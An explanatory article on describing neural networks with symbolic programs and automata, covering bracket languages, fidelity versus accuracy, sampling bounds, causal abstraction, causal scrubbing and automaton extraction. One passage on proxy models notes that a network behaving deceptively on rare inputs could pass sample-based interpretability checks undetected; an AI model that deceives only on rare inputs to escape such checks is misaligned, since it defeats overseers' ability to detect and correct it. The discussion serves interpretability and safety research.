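# Symbolic and Programmatic Descriptions of Neural Networks, and Their Limits

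## Describing a neural network in symbols

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable weights, which number in the billions in large models. During training, an optimisation procedure gradually changes the weights until the function's outputs fit a collection of examples. Nobody writes down the rule that the trained function follows, and it cannot be read directly from the weights, so interpretability researchers try to find it afterwards. Much of their work produces labels, diagrams or sentences in ordinary language, but one branch aims for symbolic descriptions. A symbolic description uses a language with discrete symbols and fixed rules to state what a network or one of its parts computes. Examples include state machines, sets of if-then rules, equations and short computer programs.

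People can disagree about what a sentence such as "this part keeps track of nesting" implies for a given input, but anyone can check what a program implies by running it. Hayes, Li and Andreas (2026) add in *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis* that a program, unlike a sentence, can replace the part it describes inside the working network.

Symbolic form alone is easy to achieve. As *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) points out, the full trace of a network's arithmetic on an input is an exact formal explanation of its output. The trace even amounts to a proof that the network gives this output, but it explains almost nothing. In *Symbols and Neurons*, a review of 273 studies, Stan, Sciavicco and Napoletano (2026) also warn that whether people can follow a set of rules depends on how many conditions it has, how long they are and how well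 their names fit the subject.

### Matching brackets

Research on symbolic descriptions relies heavily on small artificial tasks, where a person knows the right rule and can check an analysis against it. Matching brackets is a very common example. The bracket language, or Dyck language, consists of the strings in which every opening bracket has a closing partner of the same type and no two pairs cross. `([]())` belongs to it, while `([)]` and `(()` do not. The task is relevant beyond artificial examples because clauses in a sentence nest in much the same way, and a classical theorem shows that every context-free language, the standard formal model of nested structure, can be built from bracket languages by simple operations.

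The nesting depth at a position is the number of brackets still open there. Yao, Peng and colleagues (2021), in *Self-Attention Networks Can Process Bounded Hierarchical Languages*, write it as

$$d(w_{1:i}) = \text{openings in the first } i \text{ symbols} - \text{closings in the first } i \text{ symbols}.$$

They also cap the depth, because clauses embedded in the middle of other clauses rarely go more than three deep. Without a cap, the bookkeeping for the string `([]())` works as follows.

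| Last symbol | Depth | Still open | Legal next |
|---|---|---|---|
| start | 0 | nothing | `(` `[` or end |
| `(` | 1 | `(` | `(` `[` `)` |
| `[` | 2 | `([` | `(` `[` `]` |
| `]` | 1 | `(` | `(` `[` `)` |
| `(` | 2 | `((` | `(` `[` `)` |
| `)` | 1 | `(` | `(` `[` `)` |
| `)` | 0 | nothing | `(` `[` or end |

If there were only round brackets, depth alone would determine the last column, and the only memory the task would need is a counter that goes up by one at each opening bracket and down by one at each closing bracket. With two types of bracket, a counter is not enough, because the table's two rows at depth 2 permit different closing brackets. The permitted closing bracket depends on the most recent bracket still open. Keeping track of that takes a stack, which is a list where each opening bracket adds an item to the end and each closing bracket removes the last item.

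A separate counter for each bracket type cannot replace the stack. On `([)]`, the round counter runs 1, 1, 0, 0 and the square counter 0, 1, 1, 0. Neither falls below zero and both finish at zero, so the counters accept a string that the stack rejects at its third symbol. If depth is capped, the stack can hold only finitely many different contents, so a finite automaton, a machine with finitely many states that moves between them as it reads symbols, can do the whole task. For one bracket type and a cap of four, it needs five states, one for each depth from zero to four, and a sixth for strings that have already failed.

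*Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* (2026) trains the network to predict the set of symbols that may legally come next, which is the last column of the table. Training it to classify whole strings as valid or invalid would require invalid examples, and the paper notes that it is hard to choose ones that rule out shortcuts. Correct predictions of the legal next symbols still determine whether a string is valid, because a string is valid exactly when each of its symbols is legal in its position.

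### Recurrent networks and transformers

A recurrent network processes a string one symbol at a time. Its only memory is a state vector, a list of numbers of fixed length, which it updates at each symbol. In the simplest version the update is

$$h_t = \tanh(W_{x} x_t + W_{h} h_{t-1} + b),$$

where $x_t$ encodes the current symbol, $h_{t-1}$ is the old state, the matrices $W_x$ and $W_h$ and the vector $b$ hold the weights, and tanh squeezes each number into the range from −1 to 1. A further function turns the state into an output. The LSTM (long short-term memory), a widely used variant, adds a memory cell and gates that regulate what enters and leaves it.

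In *LSTM Networks Can Perform Dynamic Counting* (2019), Suzgun, Gehrmann and colleagues trained LSTMs on 10,000 strings of round brackets, none longer than 50 symbols, and tested them on strings of 52 to 100. Nine of the ten runs made no mistakes, and the tenth made one. An LSTM with a single hidden unit also learned the task, and a plot shows that unit counting, with its value rising at each opening bracket and falling at each closing one. With two bracket types, the best LSTM, which had four units, got 1.46 per cent of the long strings right. In *Memory-Augmented Recurrent Neural Networks Can Learn Generalized Dyck Languages* (2019), Suzgun, Gehrmann and colleagues showed that recurrent networks with an external stack did learn languages with two, three and six bracket types.

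A transformer, the architecture behind current language models, works on all positions of its input in parallel. It starts from tokens, which are words, pieces of words or, here, single brackets, and gives each one a vector that usually also encodes its position. The vectors then pass through a series of layers, each of which adds to them. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write one layer as

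$$h' = h + \mathrm{Attn}(h), \qquad h_{\text{new}} = h' + \mathrm{MLP}(h'),$$

leaving out a rescaling step. The running sum $h$ is the residual stream. Every component takes its input from this sum and adds its output back to it.

Attention heads move information between positions. From the residual stream at each position, a head computes a query, a key and a value, all of them vectors. It scores an earlier position $s$ for the current position $t$ by multiplying the query at $t$ with the key at $s$. The softmax function then turns the scores into positive weights that sum to one:

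$$a_{t,s} = \frac{\exp(q_t \cdot k_s / \sqrt{d})}{\sum_{s' \le t} \exp(q_t \cdot k_{s'} / \sqrt{d})},$$

with $d$ the length of the query and key vectors. The head averages the values with these weights and, after one more matrix multiplication, adds the result to the residual stream at $t$. The MLP (multilayer perceptron) treats each position separately. It multiplies the vector by a matrix, applies a simple nonlinear function to every resulting number and multiplies by a second matrix.

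Suppose a head's scores are all equal, so that it averages the values at every position up to $t$, and each value is +1 for an opening bracket and −1 for a closing one. Its output is then the depth divided by $t$. This is the first step of a two-layer transformer that Yao and colleagues designed by hand, and *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (2023) describes the rest. The first MLP converts the quotient into a distinct code for each depth. A head in the second layer then uses these codes, rather than a stack, to find the latest opening bracket with the same depth as the current position, which is the bracket that the next closing bracket must match.

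A single number inside a network often responds to several unrelated things, so researchers frequently work with features instead. A feature is a direction in the network's internal state that researchers treat as one unit of meaning. They usually find features with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rebuild the internal state as a sum of a few directions chosen from a very large set.

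### What a program can be a description of

Here is a program for the language with round brackets only. It takes the beginning of a valid string and returns the symbols that may follow.

```python
def legal_next(prefix):
    depth = prefix.count("(") - prefix.count(")")
    return {"(", ")"} if depth > 0 else {"(", "END"}
```

The program is correct, but so far it describes only the bracket language. To make it describe a particular network, we have to specify for which inputs the program and the network should agree, and in what respect.

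The weakest claim is that the program returns the same output as the network on every input in some stated range, whether or not that output is correct. If a network fails on strings of more than 80 symbols, a good description of it fails there too. For the same reason, a stack program that handles two bracket types perfectly is a poor description of the LSTMs that failed to learn them.

Such a claim can depend heavily on the range of inputs it covers. Suzgun and colleagues also gave a four-unit LSTM strings with two types of brackets, each missing only its last closing bracket, and the LSTM supplied the missing bracket without error. A stack program would give the same answers on this test, but so would a machine with one counter per bracket type, which only has to output the closing bracket for the type whose counter is not yet at zero. The LSTM's internal values looked like some complicated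 form of counting.

A claim about the sequence of internal steps requires more. The three-line program recounts the whole prefix every time, whereas the one-unit LSTM keeps a running total. In *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026) recovered a four-line program from a transformer that had learned round brackets nested up to four deep. This program works with proportions. After `(()`, the start marker makes up a quarter of the tokens, opening brackets a half and closing brackets a quarter. Opening brackets exceed closing brackets by one quarter, which equals the start marker's share, so the depth is one. Another opening bracket is legal as long as this surplus is less than four times the start marker's share.

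Yao and colleagues designed another transformer that never computes depth. Each layer cancels the innermost matching pairs, so handling strings nested up to $D$ deep takes $D+1$ layers. Apart from the cap on depth, all these procedures accept the same strings of round brackets as valid. Training may not produce the procedure a person would expect. *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods* (2023) reports that two-layer transformers trained on brackets typically do not show the stack-like attention pattern that looks natural for the task.

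Griffiths, Lake and colleagues (2025), in *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?*, make the general point using the vision scientist David Marr's distinction between computational and algorithmic levels of explanation. A computational-level account describes the problem a system solves and what an ideal solution looks like. An algorithmic-level account describes the steps and representations the system uses to solve it. Griffiths, Lake and colleagues argue that when behaviour fits a symbolic system, the reason may be that the symbolic system correctly characterises the problem, while a quite different process approximates the solution. Output alone therefore cannot show that a network uses something like the variable `depth`. Showing this requires pairing the variable with a quantity inside the network and checking that changing either has the corresponding effect, as the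 tests in the next section do.

A description can also cover a single component and leave the rest of the network as it is. In the work of Hayes and colleagues, each program stands in for one attention head. It takes a text and returns attention weights, which specify where the head gets its information. The network's own weights still determine what the head copies from there.

### How researchers obtain one

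Extraction starts from a trained network. Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2017), in *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples*, fed strings to a recurrent network, built a finite automaton from its outputs, and revised the automaton wherever the two differed. Huang and colleagues worked from the weights instead. They rewrote a transformer as a very long program in a variant of RASP, a language whose operations mirror a transformer's, and then removed the parts that made no difference. Extraction has the advantage of describing the actual network, but it may not find a description short enough to read.

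Another approach is to train a network designed to be rewritten exactly as a program. *Learning Transformer Programs* (Friedman, Wettig and Chen, 2023) restricts a transformer so that each variable has its own compartment in the residual stream and each ordinary head attends to exactly one position. After training, a fixed procedure converts the weights into a Python program that computes the same function. This guarantees faithfulness only for the restricted network. The program does not show how a standard transformer trained on the same task works.

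Another model can also write the description. Hayes and colleagues gave a language model a summary of a head's strongest attention weights on sample sentences and asked it for a Python function that reproduces them. They scored the candidates against the real head, let the language model revise the best one, and kept whichever version did better on new sentences. The language model can propose any rule that Python can express, including rules based on grammatical categories. Because it sees only samples of the head's behaviour, the only evidence that a program fits comes from testing it.

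### What people want them for

The most obvious reason to describe a network in symbols is to understand what it does, and people soon use that understanding for debugging. Friedman and colleagues paused their converted programs at chosen lines in an ordinary Python debugger to find out where errors came from. Weiss and colleagues extracted automata from recurrent networks that had scored perfectly on training and test data, and in doing so found strings that some of those networks got wrong. Testing on more strings of the usual kind might well have missed these errors.

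The more ambitious hope is to use a symbolic description to predict what a network will do. A program of a few lines applies to strings of any length, so it implies an answer for inputs that nobody has tried. Huang and colleagues start from the conjecture that if a short RASP program solves a task, a transformer trained on short inputs will also handle longer ones.

Some people want to prove properties of a network, and a description with exact rules at least lets them try. Barez and colleagues observe that behavioural tests can confirm that a model has a capability but cannot verify that it lacks one. *An Algebra of Transformers* (2026) applies formal verification to a transformer for round brackets nested at most two deep. The network matches neighbouring brackets, then matches the nearest ones left over, and accepts the string if none remain. However, people designed that transformer to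 carry out a known algorithm, whereas the algorithm in a trained network is unknown.

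## What it takes for a description to be faithful

The usual first check on a symbolic description is to give it and the network the same inputs and count how often their outputs agree. Write $N$ for the network, $R$ for the proxy (the description, run in the network's place) and $D$ for the distribution from which the inputs come. Output match, which most of the literature calls fidelity, is the probability of agreement:

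$$\text{match}_D(R, N) = \Pr_{x \sim D}\,[R(x) = N(x)].$$

Output match is defined over a particular distribution of inputs, so a figure quoted without that distribution means little. Suppose a network classifies strings of 20 round brackets as valid or invalid and never makes a mistake. Of the 1,048,576 possible strings, only 16,796 are valid. A proxy that answers "invalid" to everything has an output match of 98.4 per cent if every string is equally likely, but 50 per cent if half the test strings are valid.

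### Agreement, accuracy and plausibility

Researchers extracted if-then rules from small networks long before transformers existed, and Andrews, Diederich and Tickle (1995), in *Survey and critique of techniques for extracting rules*, gave four criteria for judging those rules. Zhou (2004), in *Rule Extraction*, defines them. Accuracy is the share of test examples on which the rules give the right answer, and fidelity is the share on which they give the network's answer. Rules are consistent if those extracted after different training sessions classify examples the same way. Comprehensibility depends on how many rules there are and how many conditions each one has. Of the four, only fidelity concerns whether the rules describe the network they were extracted from.

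TREPAN, an early and influential extraction method, shows how much fidelity and accuracy can differ. In *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*, Craven and Shavlik (1996) queried the network as a black box and used its outputs to grow a decision tree with at most 15 internal nodes. Each node tests whether at least $m$ of $n$ listed conditions hold. TREPAN chooses each test using at least 1,000 inputs. Many of these are synthetic, generated by sampling each feature separately according to how often its values occur in the training data. Synthetic inputs can combine features in ways that real examples never do, so the data used to fit the tree differ from the training distribution. Craven and Shavlik measured fidelity on real test examples.

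One of their tasks was to recognise promoters, which are stretches of DNA where the copying of a gene begins. The network was right on 90.6 per cent of the test examples and the tree on 87.6 per cent, but the two agreed on only 85.7 per cent. The tree was therefore right more often than it agreed with the network it described. Because there are only two classes, we can calculate from these figures how often the tree repeated the network's mistakes. The network was wrong on 9.4 per cent of the examples, of which the tree got about 3.75 points wrong as well and 5.65 right. Anyone using the tree to find the network's failures would have missed 60 per cent of them. On a heart-disease task, where the tree and the network agreed on 94.1 per cent of the examples, they would have missed about 10 per cent.

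Wherever the network is wrong, a rule either reproduces the error and loses accuracy or corrects it and loses fidelity. Zhou calls this the fidelity-accuracy dilemma and advises deciding what the rules are for. Someone who wants an accurate, readable classifier, and uses the network only to get one, can ignore fidelity, while someone who wants to understand the network can ignore accuracy. For the second purpose, rules that outperform the network are a problem, because they fail to reproduce some of its errors.

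A description can also be plausible, meaning that it persuades an expert, without matching the network. In *Faithful and Plausible Explanations of Medical Code Predictions*, Wood-Doughty, Cachola and Dredze (2021) studied a network that reads hospital discharge summaries and assigns diagnosis and procedure codes. For each of the 8,922 codes, they trained a linear proxy model to reproduce the network's probability from the words in the summary. They then used short passages from the summaries as explanations, with a classifier rating them in place of a clinician. It rated 65 of 99 passages from the proxy as informative, against 48 chosen by the network's attention mechanism. The higher rating does not show that the proxy's explanations were more faithful to the network.

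Their faithfulness scores also depended heavily on how they compared the proxy's outputs with the network's. When they tested only whether the proxy ranked the codes that the network would assign above the rest, it scored 0.995 (AUC). When they applied a fixed cut-off and compared yes-or-no decisions, it scored 0.416 (F1). Both scores are out of 1 and pooled over all codes. They attributed much of this gap to the proxy's outputs not being proper probabilities, but a user who needs the decisions would still get many wrong ones.

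### How much a sample can establish

Unless the possible inputs are few, nobody can run the network on all of them, so researchers estimate output match from a sample. Say a proxy and a network agree on all of 3,000 inputs drawn independently from $D$. If they in fact disagree on a fraction $p$ of the distribution, the chance of seeing no disagreement is $(1-p)^{3000}$. That chance falls to 5 per cent when

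$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/3000} \approx \frac{3}{3000} = 0.1\%.$$

So the test supports the claim, at 95 per cent confidence, that the disagreement rate on $D$ is at most about 0.1 per cent. Medical researchers call this calculation the rule of three. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends it for trials in which no patient had a suspected side effect, because the treatment could still cause it.

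The bound assumes that the test inputs were not used to build or choose the description. If a researcher tries 100 candidate programs on the same 3,000 inputs and keeps one that never disagreed, there were 100 chances for an inaccurate program to pass by luck. Correcting for this raises the bound to about 0.25 per cent. The bound also applies only to $D$. A perfect score on strings of up to 50 brackets puts no limit on disagreement on strings of 100, and later sections report measured failures of this kind.

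Even on the right distribution, a description with a low average error rate can be wrong about particular inputs. Suppose a network classifies every string of 20 round brackets correctly except for one valid string, which it rejects. An ordinary counting program agrees with the network on every other string, so if all strings are equally likely, the two disagree on about one input in a million. A test on 3,000 random strings has a 0.3 per cent chance of including the exception. It will almost certainly find no disagreement, and the resulting upper bound of 0.1 per cent on the disagreement rate will be correct. A 95 per cent chance of including the exception takes about 3.1 million random draws. Testing every string once would take only about a million tests, but at 40 symbols there are more than a trillion strings.

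The exception hardly affects an estimate of the network's average accuracy, but it matters in a system that handles a billion requests a day, where a one-in-a-million case comes up about a thousand times. If someone knows the exceptional string and submits it on purpose, its probability under $D$ is irrelevant.

The alternative to sampling is to prove that a rule holds for every input. Wurm (2025), in *Checking extracted rules in Neural Networks*, shows that deciding whether a rule holds is co-NP-complete for feedforward networks that use the common ReLU function, which replaces negative numbers with zero. One counterexample refutes a rule and is easy to check, but no known algorithm can always rule out counterexamples in time polynomial in the size of the problem, and one exists only if P = NP.

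In the proof, Wurm builds a network from a logical formula. The network's output reaches 1 only if some assignment of true and false to the variables satisfies the formula, and the rule to check is that the output always stays below 1. If only one of the $2^n$ assignments satisfies the formula, the network is much like the bracket classifier with its one exception. This is a worst-case result, and many networks may be easier to check. Wurm also distinguishes the truth of rules from their coverage, since a set of rules can hold without exception and still leave the output undetermined on many inputs.

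### Must a readable description be wrong somewhere?

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that for a real black box perfect agreement is impossible, however much checking anyone does. Rudin is mainly concerned with models that courts and hospitals use. Step by step, the argument goes like this:

1. A black box is a model too complicated for any person to comprehend. (Rudin also uses the term for models that companies keep secret, which raise other problems.)
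2. An explanation is a separate model that people can comprehend and that should replicate most of what the black box does.
3. If the explanation agreed with the black box on every input, it would equal the black box.
4. The black box would then be comprehensible after all, and nobody would need it in addition to the explanation.
5. So an explanation of a real black box is wrong on some inputs.
6. People who do not know which inputs those are cannot trust the explanation, and so cannot trust the black box either.

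Two descriptions that agree on every input define the same function, but they can differ greatly in length and in how easy they are to understand. For example, a network with two hidden units might compute $\mathrm{ReLU}(x) - \mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$. This equals $x$ for every number $x$, so "return the input" is a shorter description that is also correct. Similarly, the six-state automaton for round brackets nested up to four deep could match a network with thousands of weights on every string.

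Rudin's answer to this is that such a network was interpretable in the first place. That is close to right as advice to a court, which should use a short exact program instead of the network once it has one. But the program may have taken months to find, and finding it is the goal of a researcher who wants to know what the network computes.

This reply applies only when the network's function has an exact form short enough to read and somebody can establish that the form agrees with the network, whether by proof, by running every input or by using a translation that guarantees it. *NN2Rules* (2022) guarantees agreement but not brevity. It breaks a network down completely into a list of rules that, by design, agrees with the network on every input. A shorter list, made by keeping only some of the rules, is easier to understand but agrees less often. A network that has memorised many thousands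 of unrelated facts probably has no short exact form. Rudin's conclusion would then still hold for that network, in the sense that any description short enough to read will be wrong somewhere.

Even then, Rudin's conclusion seems too strong. Rudin points out that an explanation that agrees with the model 90 per cent of the time is wrong a tenth of the time, and concludes that nobody can trust it. Wood-Doughty and colleagues answer that one can measure the agreement and decide whether the proxy is "faithful enough" for a given use. Before relying on the proxy to explain an important prediction, one can also run both models on that input and see whether they agree. This takes little compute and removes much of the worry about not knowing where the errors are, but it cannot show whether the two models reached the same output for the same reasons.

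Rudin considers this the more important problem. A model might predict from age and criminal history whether a released prisoner will be arrested again. Both factors correlate with race in the data, so a proxy that uses race could reproduce the predictions fairly well, but it would be wrong to explain them by race, because the original model doesn't use it. Rudin thinks the news organisation ProPublica made this mistake with COMPAS, a commercial risk score used in American courts. ProPublica fitted a linear model that included race and concluded that COMPAS itself depended on race. Rudin would call such proxies "summaries of predictions" rather than explanations.

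More test cases from the same population would do little to expose the mistake, because the correlation holds there too. Changing the recorded race while keeping age and criminal history fixed would expose it quickly, because only the proxy's prediction would change.

### Matching causes inside the network

Causal match applies the same kind of experiment to a network's internal states. Its underlying theory, causal abstraction, treats the network and the description as systems of variables that determine one another. Roughly, the description is a constructive abstraction of the network if one can match each of its variables to a separate group of the network's internal values, so that changing a group has the same effect in the network as changing the matching variable has in the description. The description leaves out values that belong to no group, so it can be much simpler than the network.

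*Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) uses a network that adds three numbers to explain how an interchange intervention tests a hypothesis. The hypothesis is that the network computes $(a+b)+c$ and that its state at some location $L$ carries the intermediate sum $S = a+b$.

1. Run the network on a base input, say 1, 2, 3. The output is 6.
2. Run it on a source input, say 4, 5, 6, and record the state at $L$.
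3. Run it on the base input again, but overwrite the state at $L$ with the recorded one and let the rest of the computation continue.
4. Make the same change in the description. There $S$ becomes $4+5=9$ while $c$ is still 3, so the output should be $9+3=12$.

If the network also returns 12, the hypothesis has passed only a weak test, because a state that carried $b+c$ would give $1+11=12$ and one that carried $a+c$ would give $10+2=12$. All three hypotheses predict the same output because each source number is three more than its counterpart in the base. The source input 4, 6, 9 would distinguish them.

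| What the copied state carries | Output with source 4, 5, 6 | Output with source 4, 6, 9 |
|---|---|---|
| nothing the network uses | 6 | 6 |
| $a$ | 9 | 9 |
| $b$ | 9 | 10 |
| $c$ | 9 | 12 |
| $a+b$ | 12 | 13 |
| $a+c$ | 12 | 15 |
| $b+c$ | 12 | 16 |
| $a+b+c$ | 15 | 19 |

The full criterion asks for agreement on every pair of inputs. With $C$ for the description, $x$ for the base and $x'$ for the source, it reads

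$$C^{S \leftarrow x'}(x) = N^{L \leftarrow x'}(x) \quad \text{for all } x, x',$$

where the superscript means that the variable or location takes the value it has on $x'$. If a similar equation also holds for the location that carries $c$, Geiger and colleagues conclude that the description is a constructive abstraction of the network. For three single digits there are a thousand inputs and so a million pairs, which a computer can go through. Larger problems require sampling, and *Causal Abstraction* (2023) uses the share of interventions on which the two outputs agree as a measure of approximate abstraction. The rule of three applies to this figure as well: 3,000 random pairs without a mismatch limit the mismatch rate to about 0.1 per cent of such pairs.

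Interventions also avoid a weakness of probes, an older and simpler tool. A probe is a small model trained to read some quantity off a network's internal state, and it can find information that the network doesn't use. Geiger and colleagues construct a network in which a probe succeeds at a location that has no effect on the output. Copying that state in an interchange intervention doesn't change the output, which corresponds to the first row of the table.

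In the bracket task, the method can distinguish depth from depth divided by position. In the two-layer transformer of Yao and colleagues, the first head outputs this quotient, and the first MLP turns it into a code for the depth. The depth is 1 after both `(` and `()(`, but the quotient is 1 after the first string and one third after the second. If the head's output carried the depth, copying it from the end of the first string into the run on the second would change nothing. But a quotient of 1 at position 3 stands for a depth of 3, so with a cap of three, the copy would make the network treat another opening bracket as illegal. Copying the MLP's output instead would leave the prediction unchanged. The variable `depth` therefore matches the state after the MLP and not the one before it.

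Trained networks rarely pass so completely. Geiger and colleagues tried the method on a task in which a model reads two sentences full of words like "every", "no" and "not" and decides whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. The researchers knew one algorithm that solves the task, because the correct answers had been generated by a tree-shaped procedure that compares matching phrases and combines the results. They found that a transformer that scored 88.5 per cent on the hardest test followed parts of this procedure, but they found no sign of it in an LSTM that scored 46 per cent.

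A failed test may also just mean that the researcher looked in the wrong place. Stanford AI Lab's *Seeking human-intelligible explanations* points out that researchers have to choose which pairings of variables and locations to test, and may miss a structure that exists. A variable can also be spread over many units. *Causal Abstraction* allows for this by re-expressing the state in new coordinates, swapping the values of some of those coordinates, and converting the state back. But the pairings must be restricted. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) argues that without restrictions, almost any algorithm can pass as a description of almost any network.

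### Testing what a description leaves out

Interchange interventions check the variables that a description contains. A description also implies that everything it omits makes no difference, and many explanations of networks are wrong about this. *Causal Scrubbing* (2022), from the AI safety research group Redwood Research, describes a way to test the variables and the omissions together.

The researcher first writes the hypothesis as a diagram of steps and says which part of the network carries out each step. An algorithm then works backwards from the output, replacing the state of each part with its state from a run on another input. If the part is important under the hypothesis, that input is chosen at random from those on which the corresponding step has the same value. If the part is unimportant, any random input will do. The algorithm repeats this for the parts that feed into each part,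 and so on back through the network, so one evaluation can mix dozens of different inputs. If the hypothesis is right, the network should still do its task about as well as before.

Researchers had often tested whether a part of a network matters by setting its output to zero or to its average. Redwood Research objects that this can put the network into a state it never normally reaches, which makes a drop in performance hard to interpret. Replacing the part's output with its output on another input at least uses a value that the part really produces. The procedure also yields a single score for the whole hypothesis.

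One of Redwood Research's two test cases was a small transformer that classifies strings of round brackets. Earlier work had suggested that two of its heads check whether the string begins with an opening bracket and has as many opening as closing ones, and that a third head checks whether the depth ever falls below zero. Redwood Research scored hypotheses on a scale where 100 per cent is the network's normal loss (its average error) and 0 per cent is its loss when the correct labels are shuffled. The account of how the first two heads get their information recovered 88 per cent, the account of the third head recovered 84 per cent, and the two accounts together recovered 72 per cent.

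Together the checks form a correct algorithm for deciding whether brackets are balanced, and the network's normal loss was only 0.0003, so it made almost no mistakes. A program that runs the checks must therefore have matched the network's outputs almost perfectly on these data. Yet Redwood Research judged the same checks "subtly incorrect in several ways" as an account of how the network gets its answers.

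The other test case was induction, in which a language model finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and predicts the token that came after it. A simple description of which heads do this recovered only 35 per cent of the performance. A more complicated description, in which the heads could compare three consecutive tokens and information could travel by some further routes, recovered 86 per cent.

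Even a good score does not guarantee that a description is faithful. If two features always occur together in the data, scrubbing cannot show which of them the network uses, the same problem as in Rudin's example of race and criminal history. Scrubbing can also overrate a hypothesis that ignores a part of the network that suppresses another part. On inputs where the suppression only does harm, scrambling the suppressing part improves performance. And since the score compares average losses, a scrubbed network could in principle give different answers from the original and still score well.

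Buck Shlegeris, one of the method's developers, later commented that it had mainly contributed negative results, which led the group to give up interpretability research a few months afterwards. He thought nobody had produced a very faithful explanation of a network beyond toy size. Another commenter replied that scrubbing had confirmed several explanations of very small networks, including one of a network that does modular arithmetic. They can both be right, in which case the method works but most explanations of larger networks fail its test.

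### Proxies in current research

Many researchers now study a large network through a proxy, a second neural network whose parts are designed to be easier to interpret. Sparse autoencoders are the best-known example. A proxy learns to reconstruct the original's internal states or outputs, but it may compute them differently. It can therefore miss some of the original's features and mechanisms and introduce others. Barez and colleagues call this the proxy fidelity problem.

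The second possibility is more worrying for safety. Suppose researchers search a proxy for a mechanism that produces deceptive answers and find none. As Barez and colleagues point out, this shows only that the researchers could not find such a mechanism in the proxy. If the original behaves deceptively on one input in a million, a proxy without the mechanism can still match it on the other 999,999. Interchange interventions do not automatically help, because they also rely on a sample of inputs. If no base or source input triggers the rare behaviour, the part of the network responsible for it may stay inactive in every test.

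Barez and colleagues suggest using interchange interventions to build proxies as well as to test them. The technique comes from *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021), which changes a network to fit a description by training it so that its outputs under such interventions match those of a chosen causal model. Barez and colleagues would instead leave the original network unchanged and train the proxy to respond to interventions as the original does. This should rule out many proxies that get the right outputs in the wrong way, at least for the kinds of intervention used in training. They also hope for a theorem that would limit how far a proxy's internal computation can differ from the original's when it reconstructs the original's states to a given accuracy.

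## Finite automata extracted from recurrent networks

Researchers began writing proxies for recurrent networks around 1990. Finite automata were the obvious form to try because, like recurrent networks, they update a state at each input symbol.

A deterministic finite automaton has an alphabet $\Sigma$, a finite set of states $Q$, a start state $q_0$, a set $F$ of accepting states and a transition function

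$$\delta : Q \times \Sigma \to Q,$$

which gives the next state for every combination of state and symbol. The automaton accepts a string if it finishes in an accepting state. Take the strings of a's and b's that contain an even number of a's. Two states are enough for this language: "even", which is both the start state and the accepting state, and "odd". An a switches between them and a b changes nothing. A language is regular if some finite automaton recognises it.

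### Dividing the state space in advance

Omlin and Giles (1996), in *Extraction of Rules from Discrete-time Recurrent Neural Networks*, noticed that the state vectors of a well-trained network tend to form clusters, and they treated the clusters as states of an automaton. Each of the $N$ units in their networks takes values between 0 and 1. They cut this range into $q$ equal intervals, which divides the state space into $q^N$ cells, and explored the cells as follows.

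1. The cell that contains the network's initial state vector becomes the start state.
2. Feed the network each symbol in turn and see which cell the new vector falls into. A cell not seen before becomes a new state, and a familiar cell only gains a transition.
3. Continue from each new cell, using the first vector that reached it to represent the whole cell. This vector also determines whether the state accepts.
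4. Stop when no transition leads to a new cell, and merge any states that no further input could tell apart.

Their worked example uses a two-unit network and a language that forbids three 0s in a row. With $q = 3$ there are nine cells, and the search visits six of them. After merging, four states are enough: three for allowed strings that end in no, one or two 0s, and one for strings that already contain three 0s in a row.

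The extracted automaton depends on $q$. Cutting the range into three, six and eight intervals gave three different automata for the same network, and all three classified its 1,000 training strings correctly. Omlin and Giles suggested choosing the smallest automaton that fits the training data. They tested this on 25 networks that had learned a language defined by a random ten-state automaton. The networks misclassified 4.59 per cent of random strings of 1,000 symbols, the smallest automata 0.02 per cent, and the other automata that fitted the training data 4.41 per cent.

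This is another instance of the fidelity-accuracy dilemma. Given the gap between the two error rates, the smallest automata must have disagreed with the networks on at least 4.57 per cent of the long strings on average.

The networks failed on long strings because their state vectors drifted. Omlin and Giles (1996), in *Constructing Deterministic Finite-State Automata in Recurrent Neural Networks*, proved that setting the weights by hand and making them large enough prevents this drift, so a network with $n+1$ state units can reproduce any $n$-state automaton on strings of any length. An automaton can therefore describe some recurrent networks exactly, but training doesn't reliably produce such networks.

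### Learning the automaton from queries

A grid also becomes impractical as networks grow. With 50 units, even two intervals per unit give $2^{50}$ cells, about a thousand trillion. Weiss and colleagues avoided the grid by using L\*, an algorithm that Dana Angluin published in 1987 for learning an automaton from two kinds of query. A membership query checks whether a given string belongs to the language. An equivalence query checks whether a proposed automaton is correct and, if it isn't, returns a string that the automaton misclassifies.

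Membership queries are easy, because the network can classify any string. Suppose it has learned to accept strings of a's and b's with an even number of a's. L\* starts with the empty string, which the network accepts, and makes this the first state. The network also accepts `b`, so L\* provisionally sends `b` back to the first state. It rejects `a`, so `a` needs a second state. The network then accepts `aa` and rejects `ab`, so from the second state, `a` leads back to the first and `b` stays in the second. Both states now have a transition for each symbol, and after five queries L\* proposes the correct two-state automaton.

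A flawed network that rejects every string with more than two a's could have given the same five answers. An equivalence query should return `aaaa`, which the automaton accepts and the network rejects. The automaton had treated `aa` like the empty string, but the network gives different answers for the two when another `aa` follows. L\* therefore adds the ending `aa` to its tests.

| String | Network's answer | Answer after adding `aa` |
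|---|---|---|
| empty | accept | accept |
| `a` | reject | reject |
| `b` | accept | accept |
| `aa` | accept | reject |
| `ab` | reject | reject |

The string `aa` now needs a separate state. The counterexample `aaaa` refutes the three-state automaton as well, and a further test leads to an automaton with four states, for zero, one, two, and more than two a's, which describes the network correctly but not the language.

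The equivalence queries are the difficult part, because nobody can check a network on infinitely many strings. Weiss and colleagues approximate them with a second automaton, built from a partition of the network's state space much as Omlin and Giles did. They start with a single region and split it only when the network's outputs require it. They compare the two automata by following the same strings through both.

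1. If the network's answer to a string differs from that of the L\* automaton, the string is a counterexample and goes back to L\*.
2. If two strings $u$ and $v$ reach the same region but different states of the L\* automaton, at least one of the automata is wrong. Some ending $s$ distinguishes the two L\* states, so run the network on $us$ and $vs$.
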